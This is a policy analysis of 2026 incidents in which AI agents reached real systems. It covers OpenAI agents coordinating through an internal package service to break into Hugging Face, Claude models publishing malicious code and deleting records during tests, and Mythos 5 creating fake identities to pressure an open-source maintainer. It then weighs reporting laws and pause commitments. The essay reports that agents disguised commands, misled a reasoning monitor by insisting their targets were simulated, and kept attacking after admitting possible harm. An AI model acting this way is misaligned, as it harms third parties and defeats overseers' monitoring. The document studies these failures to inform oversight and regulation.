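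In this case the pause gave staff time to diagnose the problem, and they could lift it once they had tested their changes. However, the evidence comes only from OpenAI, which was lenient in judging which failures were minor. One failure that the safeguards missed and OpenAI rated as low severity was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before it ran.

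The account appeared on 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face break-in. The outcomes probably differed partly because people were using the long-running model and monitoring systems were running on it. OpenAI also had monitors that check a model's reasoning (chain of thought), but did not run them during the tests that led to the break-in.

### What OpenAI admitted and what it paused

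On 26 August, OpenAI published two accounts of the break-in. In the technical report, it concedes that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), uses "should have" instead and lists weaknesses in how the company passed on early warnings as one of the causes. Neither account identifies who should have acted on which sign, and the review of those decisions was still under way. Wijk and colleagues could not answer that question because their agreed scope excluded the incidents in May and OpenAI's response.

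Right after the incident, OpenAI paused the use of its most capable models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools with internet access. It later paused one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. At the end of August, its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that meeting the company's new security standards caused great cost and delay to its research. Monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

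Not all of this was a response to the break-in. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". The company had also found that Astra, an unreleased model that took no part in the attack, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI had promised to pause development at that level. So we can't attribute all the losses from the pause to ignoring the earlier signs.

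The most relevant change is that monitoring now pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June, when staff let the run continue unless somebody saw a reason to stop it. Under the new rule, the June alert would probably have led to a pause if it had counted as severe enough, since responders had confirmed that the activity was real.

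OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI made its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour after learning what the agents had done.

### Allowing for hindsight

The people on call in June saw this alert among others, and may have dealt with many that led to no serious harm. Whether they made a bad decision depends partly on how often such signs precede serious harm, and nobody has published that figure.

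Some evidence comes from a different group of agents, the ones OpenAI's staff use for coding. OpenAI monitored them and found that about 1,000 conversations, many of them deliberate tests, set off moderate alerts, according to an LLMBase summary of the company's findings from March 2026. None reached the highest level of severity. If the June alert had been like those, stopping work for every alert would have caused many interruptions with little benefit.

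But by the time the on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June, they knew that agents under test were communicating through a service meant for something else and using it to move around the network. It is therefore more useful to compare this case with other confirmed cases of this kind than with alerts, which are probably much more common.

The threshold formula gives the lowest probability of a serious outcome at which stopping is still worthwhile. Suppose a week's stop costs $1 million, a break-in costs everyone involved $50 million, and using the week for a diagnosis halves the chance of a break-in. These figures are invented, because OpenAI has published none. The threshold is then 4%, so stopping is worthwhile if more than one in 25 confirmed cases would otherwise lead to a break-in. If a one-day stop costing $150,000 reduced the chance as much, the threshold would be 0.6%.

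If companies published how many alerts they confirmed, how many runs they stopped and what they found, others could judge whether their thresholds were sensible.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, and it later found a fourth. The same outside partner had built all the tests. According to the test prompts, the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open.

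In the worst case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in the public library from which most programmers install Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded data about its users and deleted records. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts but stopped when it identified the accounts as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon its task.

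No one at Anthropic saw these signs at the time, so no one had to decide whether to act on them. The company found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 test transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was not discovered until August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. Each run in the incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so someone watching live would have had time to intervene. The January incident was probably the earliest, since the others involved newer models. If Anthropic had noticed it then, correcting one partner's set-up might have prevented the rest.

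In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures and said Claude had attacked real targets because it mistook them for part of the simulation. In September, it withdrew this explanation and said it should not have relied so heavily on the model's stated beliefs.

Anthropic had changed its mind after restarting the model from points midway through the recorded runs and editing the evidence it could see. When the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, Mythos 5 more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unmistakable. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when there were hints that nobody had authorised the attack. Anthropic concluded that its models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

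If Anthropic had stuck with its first explanation, it would have had little reason to change how it trains its models. A quick diagnosis, like the FAA's after the Lion Air crash, can leave part of the problem unfixed.

Shortly before this, Anthropic had told reporters that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That could be true of its released products, which have protections that these tests switched off, but the claim is harder to support for its research. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. Anthropic's newer monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

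In October, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations after finding that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, as it reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The company can reverse the suspension whenever it has a better form of containment. But tests are less realistic without internet access, and realism was the reason the British government's testers gave for allowing it.

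### The British test of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, stopped its own incident much faster. On the morning of 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a system where AI agents were attempting a hacking exercise. Within minutes, staff began to review the agents' actions and found that one had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. AISI's *Incident Report* says staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert, before they knew why the agents had acted this way or how many were involved.

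The later review covered 122 runs of the exercise by seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 actions that went beyond the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept its code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm, but AISI thought that in several cases the agents had come close to succeeding.

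The one-hour response is less impressive when measured from 25 July, when the behaviour began. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests live. It had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It had judged that risk acceptable for earlier models and admits it did not revisit the judgement quickly enough as the models improved. On 21 July, four days before the behaviour began, OpenAI had announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. That left little time to change a testing programme, but the announcement was an early sign for anyone giving capable agents internet access.

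### Replaying the test

AISI then tried to find out why Mythos 5 had attacked a real project. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the test as a simulation, so that the model could repeat the attack without reaching a real target. This was close to a controlled experiment, because they could change one feature of the situation or swap in a different model, keep everything else the same, and see how often the attack happened.

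One of the researchers' changes was to let Mythos 5 know that the maintainer it was targeting was a real person with no part in the test. If the model had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, this should have made it attack less, but AISI (2026) reported that it did not. When the researchers asked the model directly about the same situations, it often said that an attack would harm real people, but in the replay it frequently attacked anyway.

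During the replay, Mythos 5 often claimed in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave bad reasons for this. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though Mythos 5 was the most extreme. They recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it thinks the situation is simulated.

The experiment cannot show what the model would do if it were sure its target was real. The replay was a simulation, so a model that called it one was right, even if its reasons were poor. When the researchers told the model that the maintainer was real, it may not have believed them. Its answers to direct questions don't resolve this, because what a model says when questioned can differ from what it says while working. Anthropic found in its own investigation that Mythos 5 admitted possible harm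 more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

The attack rate in the replay doesn't measure how often such attacks happen elsewhere, because Järviniemi and colleagues built the simulation around a case in which the model had already misbehaved, with a very difficult task and some of the usual safeguards turned off.

Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replay, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Which explanation is right makes a big difference to how safe the newer models are. Suppose a model attacks in 10% of the runs where it recognises a test and 80% of the others. If it recognises about 70% of tests, it will attack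 in roughly 30% of runs overall. Someone who saw only the total might conclude that training had made this model much safer than one that attacks in 80% of all runs, although both would attack equally often when they didn't suspect a test.

A model that recognises a test may behave better because it believes it is being watched, or it may be more willing to attack because it believes its victims are imaginary. In a similar replay at Anthropic, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. To learn which effect is stronger, researchers would need to vary the two beliefs separately, but it is hard to make a capable model believe that a simulation is real without putting real people at risk.

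### Four readings of the same facts

People who accept that these incidents happened still disagree about what they show.

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident a "warning shot", meaning evidence that capable agents can get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. AISI is more cautious, stressing that it saw a small number of events under unusual conditions, but it says they show a direction that needs immediate attention.

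A second explanation is that the tests were set up badly. Meta disclosed in August that one of its models had hacked an outside system, and attributed this to a mistake by an independent testing company, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026). Anthropic believes that its four incidents would not have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. Some of AISI's prompts wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution.

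Set-up errors explain how the agents reached real systems, but not why they attacked them. In the AISI exercise, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%. The numbers are small, and some agents used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so the runs were not fully independent. Still, the difference suggests that the choice of model matters as well as the set-up. AISI also found that some agents went beyond the test even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

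A third interpretation is that the models did what people had told them to do. The testers set them hacking tasks and turned off the safeguards that block hacking. The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that AISI never told its agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. When OpenAI ran the ExploitGym tasks with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the models' tendency to attack outside systems fell by a factor of more than 100.

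This reading doesn't explain what the agents did in May, when their tasks had nothing to do with hacking. The first had been asked to fill in a spreadsheet. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and a few others refused to join in for that reason. An instruction to solve a problem doesn't normally include permission to break into another company to do it.

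The fourth reading is that the companies were showing off. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security expert Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". A company that sells AI may well benefit when people hear how capable its models are. But Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI knew it was involved, and researchers from two other organisations have read the agents' messages. Hutchins was also criticising how OpenAI presented the incident, which could be fair even if every fact in the announcement was true.

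| Reading | What it explains well | What it struggles to explain | Responses it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning shot | Similar behaviour in models from several companies | Why nearly all the known cases come from tests with safeguards off | Slower scaling, changes to training, strict containment |
| Faulty set-up | How agents reached real systems | Why some models attacked much more than others | Isolated test systems, checks on testing partners |
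| Following instructions | Why the agents kept working on their tasks | Break-in attempts during ordinary office tasks | Clear limits, solvable tasks, a way for the model to stop |
| Hype | The tone of some announcements | Victims and outsiders who confirmed the facts | Independent investigation, published records |

The first three readings can all be partly true. At OpenAI, a flawed service gave the agents a way out, impossible tasks gave them a reason to look for one, and training had rewarded similar behaviour. Preventing a repeat would mean working on all three.

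Several responses make sense whichever reading is right. Isolating tests and monitoring them live protects a company from its own configuration mistakes as well as from a misaligned model. Setting clear limits and letting a model give up on an impossible task takes little effort, and would help show whether the model or its instructions were at fault. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. People who suspect hype have as much reason to want these investigations as people who fear a loss of control.

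How people explain the incident matters more when the proposed response is expensive. Someone who blames a faulty set-up would see no need to delay training once engineers had repaired it, and someone who suspects hype might call the delay part of the publicity. A long halt to training makes sense mainly to people who think the models themselves are becoming dangerous faster than companies can learn to control them. OpenAI has partly accepted this view by keeping its largest training run on hold until it has more evidence of alignment. But Astra's hacking ability was a separate reason for caution, and it could have required a pause under OpenAI's framework even if no agent had reached Hugging Face.

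## Rules and commitments that start before the severity is settled

OpenAI's promise to pause development at the "Critical" level is an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a stated sign appears. Laws work in a similar way, since a duty or power begins only after someone shows that a required condition has been met. A rule that requires only a worrying log entry can take effect while people still disagree about severity, but one that requires a regulator to show that dozens of people are about to die will usually take effect too late to help with an early sign.

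### Promises made in advance

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy who later joined Anthropic, explained the idea in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In one example, if a developer's model becomes able to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, the developer must make sure consumers can't easily get such help from it, and must delay the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

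METR had published a similar proposal in 2023, hoping to win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry about catastrophe. Both groups can agree to a promise that has no effect until a specified warning sign appears. Suppose a company promises to pause if its models reach a certain level of ability, and the pause would cost $10 billion. Someone who thinks the models have a 1% chance of reaching that level expects the promise to cost $100 million. Someone who puts the chance at 60% expects it to cost $6 billion, but also thinks the pause would come when it was badly needed.

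A promise to pause when a certain sign appears only helps if people disagree mainly about whether the sign will appear. If they also disagree about what it would mean, they will still disagree about whether to pause when it does. Forecasters in 2023 who disagreed about AI risk expected even proof that AI could avoid being shut down to close only about a twentieth of the gap between them. Many sceptics would then have to accept a pause over a danger they still doubted, and they would have a strong incentive to reinterpret the promise or drop it.

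### How companies kept and changed their promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 AI companies promised to define the level of risk they would find intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy any model whose risk they couldn't keep below that level.

Some of these promises have worked as intended, taking effect on early signs. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it turned on stricter safeguards against biological and chemical weapons. It had not confirmed that the model passed the threshold requiring those safeguards, but it could no longer rule this out.

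The more demanding promises have proved weaker. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause to its framework that allows it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place first. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and puts the most demanding measures in the second group. Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would set the pace.

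OpenAI did slow down that summer, when it suspected that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level. So companies don't always abandon these promises when they become hard to keep, though OpenAI was also dealing with the aftermath of the break-in at Hugging Face.

The break-in exposed a different weakness in most if-then commitments, which depend on what a model can do. The signs at OpenAI in May and June concerned what its agents were already doing. An agent can leave notes for other agents on a package service without passing any ability threshold. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for serious alerts covers this kind of sign, but OpenAI wrote the rule, decides when it applies and can change it. That is the main reason to want some of these triggers in law.

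### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a developer to report a loss of control over a frontier model only if it causes death or bodily injury, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains. A developer must also report harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Deception is the only trigger that requires no injury. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not happen in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Reports are due within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings.

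New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The Illinois law closely follows the definitions in the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), so its reporting duty probably also leaves out most harmless losses of control. But it gives developers less time, requiring them to tell the state's emergency agency and attorney general about an incident within 72 hours, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. Illinois is also the first state to require independent safety audits, under a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Audits depend less on the wording of the incident rules because they happen whether or not anything has gone wrong.

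### The two bills in Congress

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to maintain the ability to stop an AI system, suspend particular users and shut the system down. It covers only systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, and only companies that earned at least $500 million from such a system in the previous year. This is much narrower than TheWrap's description of the act as applying to every AI developer.

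Four kinds of event would count as incidents:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

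Only the second requires harm. The bill would therefore apply to early signs much more readily than the state laws do. Its weakness is that "a goal that its developer did not intend" could describe many ordinary software problems, so regulators might receive more reports than they could read.

The bill would give a company 15 days to report an incident. Once the Secretary of Homeland Security determined that an incident had occurred, the department could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. The bill sets no end date for these orders, which makes them harder to drop than they need to be.

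The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set a lower threshold for reporting a loss of control than for suspending a model. A developer would have to report within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it had lost control of a frontier model, even if it had no proof and nobody had been hurt. To suspend a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

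When time is short, the bill lets the Secretary issue a provisional order based on only a preliminary determination, without first notifying the company if the danger is too imminent. That order lapses within 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on current facts. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the government has to justify the order if the company requests a hearing. Because the orders expire by default, sceptics have less reason to fear that a mistake will become permanent.

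Another part of the FRONTIER Act depends on the severity estimates that experts disagree about. It would require the largest developers to hire licensed outside organisations to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. A model's safeguards would be adequate if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, so assessors would have to estimate the probability and size of a catastrophe. An assessor who puts the probability at 0.1% and one who puts it at 25% could agree about every test result for the same model and still reach opposite conclusions, so the outcome might depend on which assessor the developer hired.

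A third bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, has an even earlier trigger. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, it would require developers of the most advanced models to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days. A company would therefore have to report that a model could do something dangerous even if the model had not yet done it.

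### Europe and Anthropic's draft

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the European market and fine the companies behind them, as The Next Web reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). Under the EU's AI Act, providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to property and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. If an evaluation raises a serious and well-founded concern about a risk across the Union, the Commission can demand safeguards before any such incident occurs, without having to show that the danger is imminent.

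Anthropic's confidential draft bill, which Politico published in October 2026, would allow a model to be stopped only at the latest stage. The government would first have to show a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The FRONTIER Act uses a similar standard but lets the government act first and defend its decision afterwards. That difference could be decisive when an agent is loose, since the attack on Hugging Face lasted only about three days. A defender of Anthropic's version can reply that a government able to halt a product on a preliminary view might use that power against a company it disliked. Courts can also act quickly in an emergency, but the government would need its evidence ready.

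| Instrument | What someone has to show | What follows | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | A loss of control that injures someone, harm from a catastrophic risk, or dangerous deception of the developer | Report in 15 days; fines up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Much the same | Report in 72 hours; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect in January 2027 |
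| Illinois SB 315 | Much the same | Report in 72 hours, plus outside audits; civil penalties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing, often without any harm | Report in 15 days, possible shutdown order; up to $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an order | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act, reports | Reasonable belief in a loss of control or other critical incident | Report in 72 hours; up to $1 million a day | In committee, with changes planned |
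| FRONTIER Act, orders | Imminent catastrophic risk | Suspension or restriction; up to $10 million a day | In committee, with changes planned |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | A dangerous capability, security breach or safety incident | Report in seven days | Introduced in the House |
| EU AI Act | Serious harm for a report; a well-founded concern for safeguards | Reports, safeguards or market limits; up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
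| Anthropic's draft | Imminent catastrophic risk, shown to a court | Government may block the model | Under revision |

Neither of the main federal bills is close to passing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in September that lawmakers had no consensus and President Trump remained opposed to regulation. Rep. Ted Lieu wants Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before its session ends in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

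### Would they have applied to the July break-in?

The dates at OpenAI are a fair test of each rule. A team saw agents using the internet without permission around 26 May. On 27 June, responders confirmed that agents under test were moving around the network. On 5 July, they found that agents had taken control of the package service. The break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force, and it probably required no report. Nobody was injured. Outside researchers later found that some agents had disguised their commands, which OpenAI might have had to report as deception. But the company didn't know about these small disguises in June, and it would have been hard to argue that they showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

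The Kill Switch Act would probably not have required a report either. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses), and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test. As Broadband Breakfast points out, OpenAI had also not released the model, and the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others. Because of that limit, the bill would not have covered the agents that reached the internet during training in May, even if the testing exclusion did not apply to them. Yet Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, and his office presents the case as a reason to pass it.

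A lawyer could still argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and an agent on another company's servers is no longer in one. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could have relied on that phrase instead.

Congress had a good reason to consider excluding tests from the reporting requirement. Testers provoke bad behaviour deliberately, and a regulator would learn little from a report every time they succeeded. The bill could instead exempt only behaviour that stays inside the test environment and require a report when something gets out. That rule would have required reports on the agents at OpenAI and the Claude models that broke into outside systems, and companies could still run harsh tests in private.

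The FRONTIER Act comes closest to what the situation needed. It doesn't define "loss of control", but agents taking over an internal service would probably qualify. If so, a report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in. If OpenAI had also interpreted the 27 June alert as loss of control, the deadline would have been 30 June. The AI Incident Reporting Act might have required a report by 4 July, or by 12 July if only the later discovery counted.

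A report would not have stopped the agents by itself. The government could not easily have ordered a stop under the FRONTIER Act, because in early July nobody had good evidence of an imminent risk to 50 people or $1 billion of property. It could not easily have ordered one under Anthropic's draft either. But a report might have helped by making someone at OpenAI gather what different teams knew. An official form with a question about what had happened would have given the leaders of the July response a reason to find out about the message board.

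The European Commission gained its powers to enforce the AI Act only after the break-in. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers tests like OpenAI's, The Next Web reported in October. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but nobody has decided whether that includes a test that reaches the real world by accident. This may soon be settled, because the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December 2026, according to a Bloomberg report that Reuters described on 4 December.

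The FRONTIER Act could also miss some important models. It applies to those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. As training becomes more efficient, companies will be able to build equally capable models below that threshold. The responsible official could raise the threshold but not lower it, so covering these models would require Congress to pass a new law.

Reporting rules are also limited as a source of evidence because the public may not see the reports. California exempts incident reports from its public records law (statute text at Counsel Stack), and the Kill Switch Act would also keep companies' nonpublic information secret. Under the FRONTIER Act, Congress and the President would receive anonymised totals each year from 2028. Hiding the details of an unrepaired weakness makes sense, but if only officials see the reports, other developers can't use them to fix the same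 fault and outside experts can't use them to revise their estimates. A short public notice after the repair would do more than a confidential report to narrow the disagreement about severity.

### Building tools before deciding to use them

Some proposals need even less agreement, because they prepare a measure without deciding to use it. In August 2026, staff at OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies asked the US government, in a statement titled "Pacing the Frontier", to help build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. More than 1,100 people had signed by 6 August, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, and the number later passed 1,200.

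Someone can support building the tools for a slowdown without wanting one today. Without them, a government that decided to slow down in 2029 might first have to spend years working out how to check compliance. To use invented figures, suppose the tools cost $1 billion and being able to slow down when necessary would save $100 billion. The tools would then be worth building if the chance of needing them were above 1%. Someone who expects governments to misuse the tools would also count each year of unnecessary delay as a loss against the $100 billion.

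The people who signed the statement work on the systems they want to be able to slow down, and many would lose money if development stalled. They may understand the technology better than most lawmakers. More than a thousand signed, but the industry has many more employees, so the signatures don't show what a typical employee thinks.

The Kill Switch Act would also require companies to maintain a working shutdown system before anyone has decided to use it. After OpenAI decided to stop its research model in July, it needed days to find every copy. The requirement would address that problem if lawmakers extended it to unreleased models. The bill also suggests gradual measures, in which a company could slow a system down, switch off one of its abilities or move users to an earlier version. A hospital, for example, would lose much less by switching to last year's model than by going without one.

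Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, proposes automatic circuit-breakers that would interrupt AI systems when something went wrong and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges already have a similar safeguard, which halts trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors have emergency shutdown systems. Gruetzemacher thinks society can install circuit-breakers for AI now with relatively little political difficulty. For the mildest incidents, they would include automated kill switches, sandboxes and points where a system must wait for a person's approval.

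A quick reset makes false alarms easier to accept. In the earlier example, a one-day stop cost $150,000 and a break-in cost $50 million. Twenty false alarms a year would cost $3 million, so a circuit-breaker would be worth having if it lowered the yearly chance of a break-in by more than six percentage points.

The proposal recommends circuit-breakers only for accidental loss of control, for example when many agents interact faster than people can supervise them. A system that deliberately resists people could adapt to an automatic response, so Gruetzemacher recommends a planned series of increasingly strong measures for that case. In the break-in at Hugging Face, the agents coordinated in ways nobody had planned but also worked around restrictions on purpose, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group. Gruetzemacher accepts that cases can overlap, which suggests a company should not rely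 on automatic measures alone.

"Low political cost" is also much more plausible for a sandbox than for the plan's larger measures, such as emergency limits on computing and splitting up a country's network. Gruetzemacher recommends making food, medicine and electricity supplies sturdier so that such a shutdown would do less harm. Sceptics about AI could support this because it would also help in floods and wars, but it would be expensive. Even a good circuit-breaker also needs a reliable way to detect trouble, which the proposal leaves to others.

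### Why a shared danger does not stop a race

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that companies may race even if they all face the same catastrophe, because each would suffer from the catastrophe no matter which company caused it.

A simple example shows why. Two companies are competing for a prize worth 10. A company that races launches its system before it is safe, which creates a 20% chance of a catastrophe that costs each company 100. The expected loss is therefore 20 for both companies, even if only one of them races. If both race, each has an even chance of the prize. If both wait, they share it safely. (The numbers are invented, and each cell gives A's expected result first.)

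| | B waits | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5, 5 | −20, −10 |
| A races | −10, −20 | −15, −15 |

If A is sure that B will race, A expects −20 from waiting and −15 from racing, so it races. B reasons the same way, and both end up at −15 when they could have had 5. Making the catastrophe ten times worse doesn't change A's choice, because A suffers the same loss from it whether it waits or races. A would then expect −200 from waiting and −195 from racing, so racing would still be better by 5.

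Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which companies launch despite an expected loss. The region is larger when the catastrophe would be worse, because companies keep racing even as the expected result falls. Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because they don't change the prize for winning.

But the table has another stable outcome. If A is sure B will wait, A gets 5 from waiting and −10 from racing, so it waits too. Tan cites a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which found that cooperation can be stable when the risk is larger than the advantage of going first. That study covers companies or countries that have not yet started to race, while Tan assumes the rival is already racing.

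A company unsure about its rival falls between these two cases. In the example, A should race only if it thinks B is more than 75% likely to race. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, that threshold rises to 97.5%. A larger danger can therefore lead a company to hold back unless it is certain that its rival will race.

Tan's result also depends on the assumption that a second company racing doesn't make catastrophe more likely. If a second hurried launch raised the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 26%, A would expect a payoff of −21 from racing against B and −20 from waiting, so it would wait. Such an increase in risk seems realistic if competition makes both companies cut corners.

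The decisions of 2025 and 2026 give each side some support. OpenAI's clause about competitors and Anthropic's weaker promise follow the logic of the race. But OpenAI held back its largest planned training run after the break-in, although its rivals were still working. One reason may be that OpenAI bore part of the risk itself, since the break-in threatened its reputation and systems.

Tan proposes changing the payoffs by making a company that launches an unsafe system liable for the harm to everyone, including its rivals, and by making the winner share the prize. In the example, if the winner had to give half the prize to the other company and B raced, A would expect −15 whether or not it raced too, so it would gain nothing by joining in. Liability would deter the worst outcomes less, because nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Tan thinks it would still discourage unsafe launches,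 since a developer couldn't know beforehand whether a failure would be small enough to lead to a lawsuit.

Fines in the American bills may not deter a company that expects to win a market worth trillions. The Kill Switch Act's maximum is $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion a year. The FRONTIER Act adds criminal penalties for wilfully defying an order, which executives can't treat as a business expense.

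Reporting rules and inspection tools could also give each company better evidence that its rivals are waiting. That is a good reason to have the tools described in "Pacing the Frontier" before a crisis, because during one a company may already be convinced that its rivals won't stop.

### Capture and small firms

Critics worry that the biggest AI companies will shape the rules to suit themselves, a problem called regulatory capture. The worry is reasonable when a company drafts the bill that would regulate it, as Anthropic did. Its draft would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of that provision wasn't precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

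The industry stands to gain the most from overriding state laws. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from adding new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office named the laws in California, New York and Illinois as targets. Giving companies one set of rules to follow would be a benefit, but states could no longer make up for a weak federal law. In November, Trahan published a new outline that would keep state laws if they protect people better, according to Broadband Breakfast, but she had not yet released new bill text.

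Capture can also happen through auditors. The developer would choose and pay the organisation that assesses it, and an assessor that gives too many bad results may lose customers. The FRONTIER Act is meant to limit this with licences, rules on conflicts of interest and a yearly government study of whether the assessors are independent. The Act also gives assessors immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they commit wilful misconduct. That may persuade more firms to do the work, but it removes a strong reason to do it carefully. A regulator could make assessors less dependent on pleasing developers by assigning them to developers itself.

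The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical incident confidentially, so an employee could have reported the agents at OpenAI that way. Someone who wanted to report a faked audit would need another way to do so.

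Support for disclosure extends beyond large companies. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for such fast-changing technology. Its support suggests that people who usually distrust regulation can accept this kind, though it doesn't show that the rules will work.

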